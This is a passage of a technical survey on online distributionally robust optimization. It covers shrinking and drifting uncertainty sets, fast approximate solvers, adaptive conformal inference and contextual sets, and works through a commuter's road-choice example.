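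Time-uniform coverage removes this danger if the driver indexes the sets by the number of trips on A instead of the number of days. The guarantee then covers every possible number of trips at once, including whichever number the driver's own choices produce. It still requires that the jam probability not depend on whether the driver goes, and that the driver decide without any clue to that morning's traffic. For example, a driver who takes A only when the sky is clear learns only the jam probability for clear mornings.

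The guarantee still holds, but learning can stop altogether. A driver with no records must allow for a 50-minute average on A, so the driver takes B and never collects a record for A. The set for A stays valid but too large to be useful. Aigner and colleagues do not face this problem, because their system observes the scenario in every round, whatever decision it makes.

The remedy is a planned trial of road A. Five jams in 25 trips would bring the worst average on A down to 39.4 minutes and justify the switch, as before, but six would leave it at 40.6 and send the driver back to B. If the true jam probability is 0.2, the chance of six or more jams is about 38 per cent, so a trial of 25 trips would often leave the driver on the wrong road. A trial of 100 trips would fail only with 42 or more jams, which is practically impossible. Each trial trip takes at most 15 minutes longer than a trip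 on road B.

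## Re-solving the problem quickly after each update

A system that updates its uncertainty set every round has to solve a new robust problem every round. This takes almost no time for a driver choosing between two roads, but on the largest network problem that Aigner and colleagues tried, each exact solution took 21 minutes on average. Faster methods find approximate solutions, and some of these approximations weaken the safety guarantee.

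### Why exact solutions become slow

Most solvers cannot handle a min-max problem directly, because the inner maximum changes with every candidate decision. The usual remedy is duality, which replaces the inner maximisation with a minimisation of equal value, so that a single minimisation remains. If the set limits the probability of scenario $s_k$ to the interval from $l_k$ to $u_k$, the result is

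$$\min_{x\in X,\ z,\ \alpha\ge 0,\ \beta\ge 0}\ z-\sum_k l_k\alpha_k+\sum_k u_k\beta_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad z-\alpha_k+\beta_k\ \ge\ \ell(x,s_k)\ \text{ for every } k.$$

This problem has one constraint and two extra variables for each scenario. Its size depends on the number of scenarios but not on the number of observations.

A Wasserstein problem over continuous outcomes grows with the data, because every observation is a point from which the adversary can move probability. Wang and Stellato consider losses that are the largest of several pieces. For example, a cost with a penalty above some threshold has two pieces. A general form of their problem has one constraint for each combination of data point and piece, and each constraint adds two auxiliary variables per uncertain quantity. With 300 stocks, two pieces and 5,000 days of returns, this makes 10,000 constraints and 6 million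 auxiliary variables.

Even for a fixed decision, a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to the number of data points raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the data multiplies the time by about 2.8. The extra data help little when there are many uncertain quantities, because the radius shrinks very slowly.

### A gradient step for the adversary

Aigner and colleagues avoid the min-max problem by letting the two players take turns. The algorithm keeps a distribution $p_t$ for the adversary and a decision $x_t$. Each round has four steps.

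1. Raise the probability of each scenario in proportion to its cost under yesterday's decision: $\tilde p_k = p_{t-1,k}+\eta\,\ell(x_{t-1},s_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a gradient step, because the average cost is linear in the probabilities and its gradient is the list of costs.
2. Project the result onto the current ambiguity set, which means taking the member of the set closest to it. This is $p_t$.
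3. Solve the ordinary stochastic problem for $p_t$ to obtain $x_t$.
4. Act, observe the scenario and update the set.

Suppose the driver's records limit the jam probability on road A to at most 0.4. Yesterday the adversary's distribution was 0.7 for a clear road and 0.3 for a jam, and the driver took A. Road A takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, so a step of size 0.01 adds 0.2 and 0.5 to the probabilities, giving 0.9 and 0.8. The closest distribution to these values has a jam probability of 0.45, but the closest one in the set has 0.4. Road A then averages 32 minutes, compared with 40 on B, so the driver stays on A.

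Step 3 is the same kind of problem as the original. In a street network, for example, the system averages the travel times on each street under $p_t$ and runs a standard shortest-path algorithm. The decisions can therefore be integers, as long as the system can solve this problem exactly.

### The dynamic regret bound

Aigner and colleagues measure the loss from approximation by the dynamic regret,

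$$R_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{p\in\mathcal P_t}\mathbb E_p[\ell(x_t,Z)]-\min_{x\in X}\max_{p\in\mathcal P_t}\mathbb E_p[\ell(x,Z)]\right).$$

This is the average gap between the worst-case cost of the decision made and the best worst-case cost available for that round's set. It is "dynamic" because the benchmark is a new best decision in every round instead of one fixed decision for the whole run. With $K$ scenarios and costs between $-G$ and $G$, the bound for interval sets is

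$$R_T\ \le\ G\sqrt{\frac{2K\,h(T)}{T}}+\frac{2G}{T},\qquad h(T)=8K\ln(\pi T)\,(2+\ln T),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $h(T)$ is an upper limit on the path length, which adds up half the squared distances between members of successive sets.

For 10 scenarios and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about $4.3G$, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed $2G$. It first falls below $2G$ after about 64,000 rounds and reaches $0.6G$ after a million. With 50 scenarios, it is five times as large. Part of the excess comes from $h(T)$, which at 10,000 rounds is about 9,290, close to the limit of 10,000 that the path length cannot exceed for any distributions. Using the actual widths of the intervals with $\delta=0.1$ lowers $h(T)$ to about 780 and the bound to about $1.25G$, which is still more than half the largest possible gap.

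The bound also holds without the gradient step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any $p_t$ in the current set, the average costs of $x_t$ under $p_t$ and under the worst distribution differ by at most $G\sqrt K$ times the distance between the two distributions. Summing over the rounds gives the expression above. A system that uses the observed frequencies as $p_t$, and so has no protection, satisfies the same bound. The regret falls because the sets shrink, and the bound gives no reason to prefer one choice of $p_t$ to another.

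### Experiments with the online algorithm

The evidence for the algorithm at practical lengths therefore comes from experiments. Aigner and colleagues used the 15 smallest suitable mixed-integer linear problems from MIPLIB and the 10 smallest convex mixed-integer quadratic problems from QPLIB, two public collections of test problems. They created scenarios by randomly changing the cost coefficients by up to 50 per cent. They also tested network design, in which a planner chooses flows and capacities to minimise cost when demand at the nodes is uncertain. The average times per round with interval sets were as follows.

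| Problem | Scenarios | Online | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPLIB | 10 | 52.4 s | 115.8 s |
| MIPLIB | 50 | 57.7 s | 176.7 s |
| QPLIB | 2 | 170.2 s | 271.4 s |
| Network, 50 nodes | 10 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Network, 200 nodes | 10 | 1.2 s | 38.7 s |
| Network, 200 nodes | 50 | 4.7 s | 1,282.2 s |

The exact method also failed to finish two problems within an hour, one from MIPLIB with 50 scenarios and one from QPLIB. The speedup is about twofold on the general problems and up to 270-fold on the networks, so it is worth measuring on the problem at hand. In a 10,000-round run on one MIPLIB problem, the average worst-case cost of the online decisions approached that of the exact ones.

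In a further comparison on MIPLIB problems with 10 scenarios, the online algorithm averaged 26.8 seconds, the unprotected method, which trusts the observed frequencies, averaged 26.6, and the exact method averaged 45.6. Speed is therefore no reason to choose the online algorithm over the unprotected method. However, its gradient step can lower the worst-case cost while data are scarce, which a builder can check by running both methods side by side.

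The last experiment follows a driver who crosses Chicago every morning on a simplified street map. In one of the ten scenarios, every street takes its normal time, and in the others, each street takes a random time between zero and twice its normal time. In the run that Aigner and colleagues show in detail, the route at first differed from the true optimum in two places. One difference disappeared in round 1,879 and the other after round 3,661, or about ten years of daily trips. The early routes may still have been almost as fast as the optimum, since several routes across a city can have nearly the same average time.

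### Compressing the data stream

For continuous outcomes, Wang and Stellato keep the problem small by grouping the data into a fixed number of clusters and replacing each cluster with its mean, weighted by its share of the data. Their algorithm then places a shrinking Wasserstein ball around this compressed distribution. It fully solves the robust problem over the ball on scheduled rounds, and on other rounds it takes a gradient step or keeps the old decision.

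Regrouping all the data in every round would become slow, so the faster version clusters in two stages. In the experiments, it maintains up to 500 small clusters. A new observation joins a nearby small cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one, and the two closest clusters merge to make room. Every 50 rounds, the algorithm groups the centres of the small clusters into the 15 final clusters. Memory use and clustering time do not grow as more data arrive.

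The benchmark for the regret is strict. Wang and Stellato compare the decision of round $t$ with the best robust decision for the uncompressed set of round $t+1$, which includes an observation that the system had not yet seen. Their bound has three parts:

- a term that falls as data accumulate, at the same rate as the radius
- the tolerance of the solver
- a gap proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and its compressed version.

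The bound also requires the boundaries between clusters to stop changing at some point.

The compression gap shrinks only when clusters are added, not when more data arrive. If a travel time is spread evenly between 20 and 50 minutes, three clusters leave a gap of 2.5 minutes and 15 clusters leave a gap of 0.5 minutes. With ten independent quantities, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many clusters.

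The real loss can be much smaller than this distance, because merging matters only where the loss function bends. Suppose the driver merges all mornings on road A, clear and jammed, into a single trip of 26 minutes. This loses nothing if the driver cares about the average time. But if only the minutes beyond 30 count, the true average lateness is 4 minutes (20 minutes on one fifth of mornings), while the lateness computed from the merged trip is zero. A transport budget of 3 minutes raises the worst case only to 3, which is still below the true average. Wang and Stellato derive corrections for this error. Here the correction is 4.8 minutes, which gives a valid bound of 7.8.

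They tested the method on simulated returns of 300 stocks over 5,000 days, minimising the average loss on the worst 20 per cent of days. With 15 clusters, each solve took about 0.3 seconds throughout, while the uncompressed problem eventually took more than 1,000 seconds. The two methods performed almost equally well on new data. In another test, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a weighted sum of features, and allowed it to use only 10 of 22 features, which makes the problem mixed-integer. Solving the compressed problem took about 4 milliseconds, and the solutions matched the uncompressed ones on new data. Clustering without a Wasserstein ball gave a loss about three times as high, so the ball offset much of the performance lost by merging data points.

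The results on safety are weaker. The share of the 30 repetitions in which the computed value bounded the cost on new data rose towards 80 per cent, so the bound still failed in about one in five. Wang and Stellato also chose the radii partly by their performance on the test data, whereas a deployed system would have to set aside some of its own observations to choose them.

### First-order methods for convex problems

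If the decisions form a convex set, the system can improve the current decision slightly in each round instead of solving for a new one. It then only has to find the worst distribution for the current decision. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) reduces this task to dividing the transport budget among the data points.

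In a sample of ten mornings on road A, two jammed trips took 50 minutes each and eight clear trips took 20. We assume that no trip can exceed 60 minutes and count any time beyond 30 minutes as lateness. A budget of 3 minutes per morning lets the adversary add 30 minutes in total. Lengthening both jammed trips to 60 minutes uses 20 minutes of the budget and adds 20 minutes of lateness. Lengthening a clear trip to 60 would use 40 minutes and add 30 minutes of lateness, but only 10 minutes of the budget remain, so the adversary moves a quarter of one clear morning's probability to 60 minutes. Average lateness rises from 4 to 6.75 minutes. Only one morning had to be split, and in general the worst distribution needs at most one more point than the sample contains.

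*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) applies this procedure to streaming data. After each observation, the algorithm centres the ball on the data so far and finds a nearly worst-case distribution for the current decision. It then moves the decision one step in the direction that lowers the loss under that distribution, and projects it back onto the permitted set. The output is the average of all decisions so far, so the permitted set must be convex. This works for order quantities but not for routes, because the average of two routes is not a route. The method also requires independent draws from one distribution and a loss made up of finitely many pieces, each convex in the decision and concave in the outcome.

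Because this method keeps the radius fixed, its decisions approach the best robust decision for a ball around the true distribution, not the stochastic optimum. They therefore keep some protection against corrupted records or a later change in the data source. The gap to that robust optimum shrinks more slowly with new data when there are more uncertain quantities. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which penalises squared movements, halving the bound on this gap takes at least 16 times the data.

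The experiments concern a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. With five possible demand levels, the average gap fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to 0.0000055 after 10,000. The method processed the whole stream in 0.02 seconds, while repeated exact solving took 0.59 seconds. Chen and colleagues also trained the method on daily bike rentals from January to September 2012 and evaluated it on the following three months. Its mean profit was 2.4 per cent lower than that of the non-robust version, but its worst-case profit was 59 per cent higher. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the method, because the evaluation used a ball of the same radius as the training. Both tests have a single uncertain quantity, so they do not show how well the method works with many.

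### Certificates at any time

In *Data assimilation and online optimization with performance guarantees*, Li and Martínez (2019) give each decision a certificate, an upper bound on its true average cost that holds with a stated probability.

The algorithm runs on three time scales. Data arrive slowly, the decision changes several times between arrivals, and an inner routine computes a certificate for the current decision faster still. The inner routine uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection because it moves towards one corner of the permitted region at a time. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm continues from its current decision and reuses the corners it has already found. A decision with a certificate is available once the inner routine first finishes, and more computing time only improves it.

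The data must arrive slowly enough for the inner routine to keep up. Li and Martínez also offer a version that summarises the data with fewer, weighted points, much as Wang and Stellato do with clusters. However, the method applies to a narrower class of problems. The decisions must be continuous, with constraints approximated by penalties, and Wang and Stellato note that the loss must be strongly concave in the uncertain quantities.

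In *A Recursive Domain- and Objective-Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, Kaiser and Sutter (2026) take a single Frank–Wolfe step per update while re-estimating both the objective and the permitted region from data. The method requires a smooth, convex objective and a convex, bounded region. The final error depends on how accurate the estimates become. Each new point is a weighted average of the old point and a corner of the latest region, so it can lie outside that region if the region has moved. A system with safety constraints has to check for this before it acts.

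### What approximation does to the guarantee

An error in the outer minimisation can lead to a more expensive decision, but it does not invalidate the worst-case bound on that decision's average cost. The bound holds for all decisions at once whenever the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. The system may therefore use any shortcut to find a decision, provided that it computes the worst-case value of the one it uses.

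An error in the inner maximisation does affect safety, because a search for the worst case that stops early returns too low a value. If the search may fall short by up to $\varepsilon$, Li and Martínez add $\varepsilon$ to the certificate, which still holds with the same probability. Another solution is to use the dual problem, where any values of $z$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that satisfy the constraints give an upper bound on the worst case, even if the solver stops before reaching the best ones.

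Step 3 of the online algorithm of Aigner and colleagues computes the objective value for only one member of the set, so the result can be below the worst case. If the set allows a jam probability of up to 0.4 and $p_t$ has 0.3, the algorithm gives 29 minutes for road A, while the worst case is 32. For interval sets, the system can compute the worst case quickly by giving every scenario its lowest permitted probability, then distributing the rest, starting with the worst scenario and stopping at each upper limit. It can do this for several candidate decisions, including yesterday's and the one based on observed frequencies, and use the one with the lowest worst case.

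This check is still needed when regret is low, because an average gap of one minute over 100 rounds can come from a gap of 100 minutes in a single round. If the uncertainty is in a constraint, the system should verify each new decision against the whole current set before acting. If each new set lies inside the last, yesterday's verified decision remains a safe fallback, as in predictive control.

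### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the time between decisions. A planner who decides once a day can wait 21 minutes for an exact solution and does not need an approximation.

If that is too slow, the next option is to solve in batches. Suppose the solving time grows as the number of observations to the power 1.5 and reaches 1,000 seconds after 5,000 rounds. Solving in every round would take 23 days in total. Solving only when the data have doubled takes less than half an hour, because all the solves together take about 1.5 times as long as the latest one. While the source of data stays the same, the old decision's certificate remains valid between solves, and the only loss is that the decision rests on a somewhat wider set.

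The other methods suit systems that must respond to new data within seconds.

| Method | Problems it suits | Work per update | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient (Aigner and colleagues) | Finite list of scenarios; integer decisions allowed | Gradient step, projection, one stochastic problem | Average gap that shrinks with the sets |
| Compression (Wang and Stellato) | Continuous outcomes; integer decisions allowed | Clustering and a small robust problem | Gap that only more clusters reduce |
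| First-order steps (Chen and colleagues) | Convex decisions, piecewise concave loss | Worst distribution and one step | Gap that shrinks slowly with many quantities |
| Data assimilation (Li and Martínez) | Continuous decisions, strongly concave loss | Repeated Frank–Wolfe and gradient steps | Chosen tolerance, if data arrive slowly enough |

A system can also combine these methods. Wang and Stellato take a gradient step in every round and solve the problem in full every 200 rounds. The full solutions keep the decision from falling steadily behind as the set changes, and the gradient steps between them use new data with little computation.

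## Widening or moving the set when conditions drift

The shrinking sets described so far weight old and new observations equally, so when the source drifts, they shrink around the wrong value. Suppose a mean rises by 0.001 per round, and each observation is the mean of its round plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 rounds, the statistical error of the overall average is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. But the observations are about 5,000 rounds old on average, so their average is about 5 below the current mean.

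Time-uniform intervals fail much earlier than that. With normal noise, a total error of 0.1 and the error schedule of Aigner and colleagues, the lag exceeds the half-width of the interval after about 470 rounds. If the system keeps the running intersection of the intervals, the mean leaves it after about 435 rounds. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the intersection stays non-empty until about round 1,200, so in between the system uses a narrow set that looks plausible but doesn't contain the mean.

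### How many old observations to keep

The simplest remedy is a window: the system averages only the last $n$ observations. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the mean moves by $v$ per round, the error is roughly

$$E(n)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{v\,n}{2}.$$

The first term is the statistical error, and the second is the lag, because the observations in the window are about $n/2$ rounds old on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives $n^{3/2}=\sigma/v$, so the best window is

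$$n^*=\left(\frac{\sigma}{v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

In the example, this is $1{,}000^{2/3}=100$ observations.

| Window | Statistical error | Lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.01 |

Collecting more data no longer helps once the window is full. The error stays at 0.15 while the drift continues, and halving the drift would reduce it by only a fifth.

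A set with guaranteed coverage of the mean has to be wider than this. For a 95 per cent interval, the statistical term grows by a factor of 1.96, the best window is 157 observations and the radius is 0.24. If the set must cover the mean in all 10,000 rounds of a run with 90 per cent probability, the union bound gives a window of about 270 observations and a radius of 0.40. With normal noise, no fixed radius can guarantee coverage for ever, because each fresh window brings a new chance of a large error. Time-uniform coverage under drift therefore requires either limiting the system's lifetime or letting the radius grow slowly.

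### Weighted data and a drift allowance

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, extend this reasoning from means to whole distributions. They place a Wasserstein ball around the past data, with weight $w_k$ on the observation from $k$ rounds ago. Their central assumption is a drift profile, a list of bounds $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ where $\theta_k$ limits the Wasserstein distance between the distribution $k$ rounds ago and the next round's distribution. If the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ per round, then $\theta_k=k\rho$.

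Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the data. Keehan and colleagues measure what remains by the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

which equals $n$ for $n$ equal weights and 1 if a single observation has all the weight. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, their result implies that the ball contains the next round's distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is

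$$\varepsilon=\sum_k w_k\theta_k+\max\left\{R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{N_{\text{eff}}}},\ \frac{C}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,q}}\right\}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible distance between two outcomes, and $C$ is a constant that is usually unknown. With $m$ uncertain quantities, $q$ is just under 1/2 if $m$ is 1 or 2, and $1/m$ if $m$ is larger. The first term is the drift allowance. The proof derives it by pairing each old observation with an imaginary one from the next round's distribution. The two are on average at most $\theta_k$ apart, so replacing the old observations with their partners moves the centre of the ball by at most the weighted sum of these bounds.

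Suppose recorded travel times on road A average 26 minutes, and the travel-time distribution moves by at most 0.02 minutes a day. The data in a 100-day window are 50.5 days old on average, so the drift allowance is about 1 minute. If sampling error alone requires a budget of 3 minutes, the radius becomes 4 minutes and the worst average on A rises from 29 to 30 minutes. The formula's statistical term is larger than the 3 minutes assumed here. It is at least 9.8 minutes for times between 20 and 60 minutes, 100 equally weighted days and $\beta=0.05$. Keehan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the radius on the performance of the resulting decisions, which gives a usable set but loses the formal guarantee.

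They also derive the best shape for the weights. For order 1 and steady drift, the weights should fall linearly with age until they reach zero. In the example with the drifting mean, the best triangular weights cover the last 144 observations and lower the total error from 0.150 to 0.144. Exponentially declining weights, a popular choice, do no better here than a plain window. Triangular weights help only slightly in this example, but Keehan and colleagues find that these weights beat both alternatives across a wide range of settings.

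Intersecting sets is less useful with drift than without it. One could draw a ball around each observation, enlarge it according to the observation's age, and intersect all the balls. Keehan and colleagues show that this intersection can have valid coverage but never shrinks to a point, even if there is no drift and every observation is identical, because each ball is built from only one observation and so keeps a large radius.

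### What the builder must know about the drift

The guarantee requires an upper bound on future drift, which cannot be established from past data. Slow change in the past is evidence that change will stay slow, but it does not rule out faster change later. Keehan and colleagues assume that the drift profile is known and suggest tuning its parameters in practice.

A wrong guess about the drift does little harm through the choice of window. Misjudging the drift by a factor of 2.8 makes the window half or twice the best length, which raises the error only from 0.15 to 0.17. A wrong guess does much more harm through the allowance. If the mean in the example really moves by 0.003 per round, the lag of the 157-observation window is 0.24, as large as the radius of the 95 per cent interval, and coverage falls to about 50 per cent.

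A bound on gradual drift also gives no protection against jumps. When overnight roadworks raise the time on road A from 26 to 55 minutes, the distribution moves by 29 minutes in one day, and an allowance large enough for this would make the set useless on every other day. The theorem does not apply directly to a random walk, because the drift bounds of a random walk hold only with high probability. Keehan and colleagues point out that the weights derived for such a profile are still likely to work well.

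The weights must not depend on the outcomes either. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes the same condition for weighted conformal calibration, which gives past errors more weight the closer their source is to the current one. A system that keeps trying different windows and uses whichever looks best on recent data violates this condition, unless it evaluates the final choice on data that wasn't used to make it.

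If the builder knows the pattern of the drift, the system can move the set instead of widening it. Suppose the mean in the example rises at a constant but unknown rate. A line fitted to all 10,000 observations predicts the next mean with a standard error of about 0.02, compared with the window's 0.15. But if the trend reverses, the fitted line keeps moving the set in the wrong direction. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) builds Wasserstein sets for quantities that evolve over time in a linear system, even when measurements are noisy and show only part of the system's state.

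A builder who knows only the limits within which the distribution moves could use one fixed set that contains every distribution it might reach. According to *Online Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020), such a set can make decisions very conservative.

### Adjusting the set after each hit or miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, needs no bound on the drift. It builds on ordinary conformal calibration but replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes every round:

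1. The system sets the radius at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the past errors.
2. It acts, observes the outcome and records $\text{err}_t=1$ if the outcome lies outside the set (a miss) and 0 if it lies inside (a hit).
3. It updates the working level by $\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Starting from a level of 0.1, one miss raises the radius from the 90th to the 94.5th percentile of past errors, and nine hits bring it back. Three misses in a row lower the level to −0.035. The rule sets the radius to infinity when the level is below zero, so the radius stays infinite for at least seven rounds. A robust optimiser usually cannot work with an infinite set, so the builder has to supply a largest set that contains every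 physically possible outcome.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ rounds

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the level $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1 and the step size $\gamma$ is 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 rounds is within 0.95/50 = 0.019 of the target, whatever the data. When the level is below 0, the set is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. When it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates shows that $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1$ equals $\gamma$ times the shortfall of misses relative to the target. Since the level cannot fall below −0.05 or rise above 1.05, there can be at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 misses more than the target of 100 and at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 fewer, which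 gives a range of 81 to 103 misses.

The same argument works if the system records broken constraints instead of outcomes outside the set. The upper limit of 103 failures in 1,000 rounds still holds, provided the builder caps the working level at 1 and the largest set leads to a decision that never breaks the constraint. Ambiguity sets are harder to adjust this way, because nobody observes whether a set contained the true distribution.

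The step size determines how quickly the system reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it gave stable levels and still followed the shifts they saw. With that value, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds, which rules out very little, and falls to 0.019 after about 9,500. A larger step gives a tighter bound but makes the set alternate between too large and too small.

In their first test, Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of stock prices with a standard model, refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage and measured it over periods of 500 days. Coverage of the adaptive sets stayed as close to the target as it would have if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. Coverage of sets with a fixed level moved far from the target, for example during the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.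 The main comparison exaggerates the contrast, because Gibbs and Candès chose its four stocks from 12 to show clear failures of the fixed method, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

The second test used the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020, ordered from east to west to imitate the order of reporting on election night. The fixed method's coverage fell sharply when the sequence reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90 per cent.

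The results also depended on the error measure. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each volatility error by the forecast, coverage swung much more widely, because the typical size of the errors then changed with the market. The adaptive level changes only the size of the set, so a good forecast is still needed to move its centre. Without one, the driver with roadworks on road A gets a very wide set centred on an outdated forecast of 30 minutes.

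### Why the long-run average is not enough

A method can have the correct long-run miss rate and still produce uninformative sets. If it returned the set of all outcomes in nine rounds out of every ten and the empty set in the other, it would miss exactly 10 per cent of the time without using any data. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) raises this objection and argues for judging methods by training-conditional coverage, the probability of covering the next outcome given all the data seen so far.

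The average can also hide a run of misses. Suppose traffic on road A becomes steadily more predictable for 180 days, so that even a shrinking set keeps covering the travel time. With a step size of 0.05, the working level rises from 0.1 to 1. If the traffic then changes abruptly, the set can miss 23 times in a row before the level falls below zero. That is 23 misses in 203 days, or 11 per cent, and the guarantee holds throughout. Average coverage over 500 days, as in the volatility test, could easily hide such a run.

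Gibbs and Candès have a result for single rounds, but it assumes that a stable random process drives the shifts and that the calibration rule stays fixed. Even in the ideal case with no drift and a step size of 0.005, it limits the typical deviation of the miss probability only to 0.05, half the target of 0.1.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of this instability is unavoidable. If every set had exactly 90 per cent coverage and misses were independent, the number of misses in a million rounds would have a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 holds that number within 19 of the expected 100,000, so it must repeatedly depart from the ideal set to correct the count.

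Some methods must keep their long-run miss rate within a multiple of $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on any data. When the data are in fact independent draws from one source, the per-round coverage of such a method still deviates from the target, and the smallest total deviation it can guarantee over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$. Ordinary conformal calibration already has a total deviation of order $\sqrt T$ in this case, so a limit with $\beta$ up to 1/2 does not worsen the rate, but a tighter limit does. A constant step size corresponds to $\beta=1$, and its per-round coverage keeps fluctuating.

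Shrinking the step over time lets the coverage settle, though more slowly than necessary. For $\beta=1/2$, the total error grows like $T^{3/4}$. Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using the ordinary conformal set and overriding it only when the number of misses is about to break the limit. This helps mainly in stable periods. Under drift, an ordinary set based on all past errors may reach the limit repeatedly, and the only overrides that work on any data are the set of all outcomes and the empty set.

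The method in *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) guarantees at least nine hits after every miss when the target miss rate is 10 per cent, so the driver's 23 misses in a row could not happen. This holds under the paper's assumptions, which include a limit on the size of the errors. However, if the errors can take any value up to that limit, only a set that contains every possible outcome can guarantee the nine hits. A robust system would then have to make its most cautious decision nine times after each miss.

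Outcomes often arrive late, for example when a planner learns a week's demand only after placing the next order. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of $\tau$ rounds by running $\tau$ interleaved copies of the update rule, each with its own working level. With a seven-day delay, one copy covers Mondays, another covers Tuesdays, and so on. The original bound holds for each copy on its own rounds, but adding up the seven bounds raises the overall bound after 1,000 days from 0.019 to 0.133.

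### Sets that depend on the current context

Some changes are visible in advance. Rain, the hour of the day and last hour's wind output are covariates, which means that the system can observe them before it decides. A conditional or contextual uncertainty set uses them to select the plausible outcomes for the current situation. Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage (2022), in *Data-driven conditional robust optimization*, write the problem as

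$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{z\in U(\psi)}\ \ell(x,z),$$

where $\psi$ is the current value of the covariates and $U(\psi)$ the set for that value. Their method uses neural networks to sort past situations into clusters and to learn a separate set for each one. If the set reaches the target coverage in every cluster, it also does so overall. The reverse is false, as the earlier example of weekdays and weekends showed. In a test on US stocks, conditional sets reduced portfolio risk by up to 15 per cent when the covariates carried a strong signal about future returns.

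The context can also be the previous outcome. Sharma's *Optimization under Variable Uncertainty* (2020) studies "connected" sets, whose parameters in each period depend on what happened in earlier periods. When planning for several periods, a planner can then account for how today's result will move tomorrow's set.

Gamboa, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization*, build the set directly from past cases. If past situations $x_s$ had outcomes $y_s$, the set for a new situation $x$ is

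$$Y_\Gamma(x)=\left\{\sum_s\theta_s y_s:\ \theta_s\ge 0,\ \sum_s\theta_s=1,\ \Big\|\sum_s\theta_s x_s-x\Big\|\le\Gamma\right\}.$$

The set contains every weighted average of past outcomes for which the same weights, applied to the past situations, give an average within a tolerance $\Gamma$ of the current situation. Suppose a driver must choose between road A and road B, and B takes 40 minutes at worst. On road A, two dry mornings took 20 and 24 minutes, and two mornings with 10 millimetres of rain took 40 and 50. Without rainfall as a covariate, the set for A runs from 20 to 50 minutes. For a morning with 5 millimetres of rain and no tolerance, it runs from 30 to 37, so the driver takes A. With a tolerance of 2 millimetres, it runs from 26 to 42.2, so the driver takes B.

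If the new situation lies outside the range of past ones, the set is empty unless the tolerance is large enough to reach that range. At the smallest sufficient tolerance, the set usually contains a single point, so the optimisation allows for no uncertainty when the situation is least familiar. With many covariates, almost every new situation lies outside the range. Gamboa and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance avoids the single point, and in their experiments they set it 10 per cent above the minimum. However, this does not ensure any particular coverage.

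The method was tested on scheduling power generation and reserves one hour ahead, with wind data for ten generators on a standard model network of 118 nodes. The set used a rolling window of 720 hours (30 days). The covariates were each generator's output in the previous hour and the hour of the day.

| Set | Cost, change from first row | Hours with load shedding | Hours with wasted wind |
|---|---|---|---|
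| No covariates | – | 0.14% | 3.61% |
| Hour of day | −1.3% | 0.14% | 7.64% |
| Previous output | −6.2% | 0.83% | 7.78% |
| Both | −6.9% | 0.69% | 10.0% |

Load shedding means cutting off some customers, and the table counts the hours in which this exceeded 0.1 per cent of demand. Using both covariates reduced cost by 6.9 per cent but increased these hours from the equivalent of about 12 a year to about 60. Gamboa and colleagues regard any frequency below 1 per cent as low risk. Even so, some of the saving may come from weaker protection instead of better information. Separating the two effects would require shrinking the set without covariates until it caused as much load shedding, then comparing the costs. Using the hour of the day alone saved less but did not increase load shedding.

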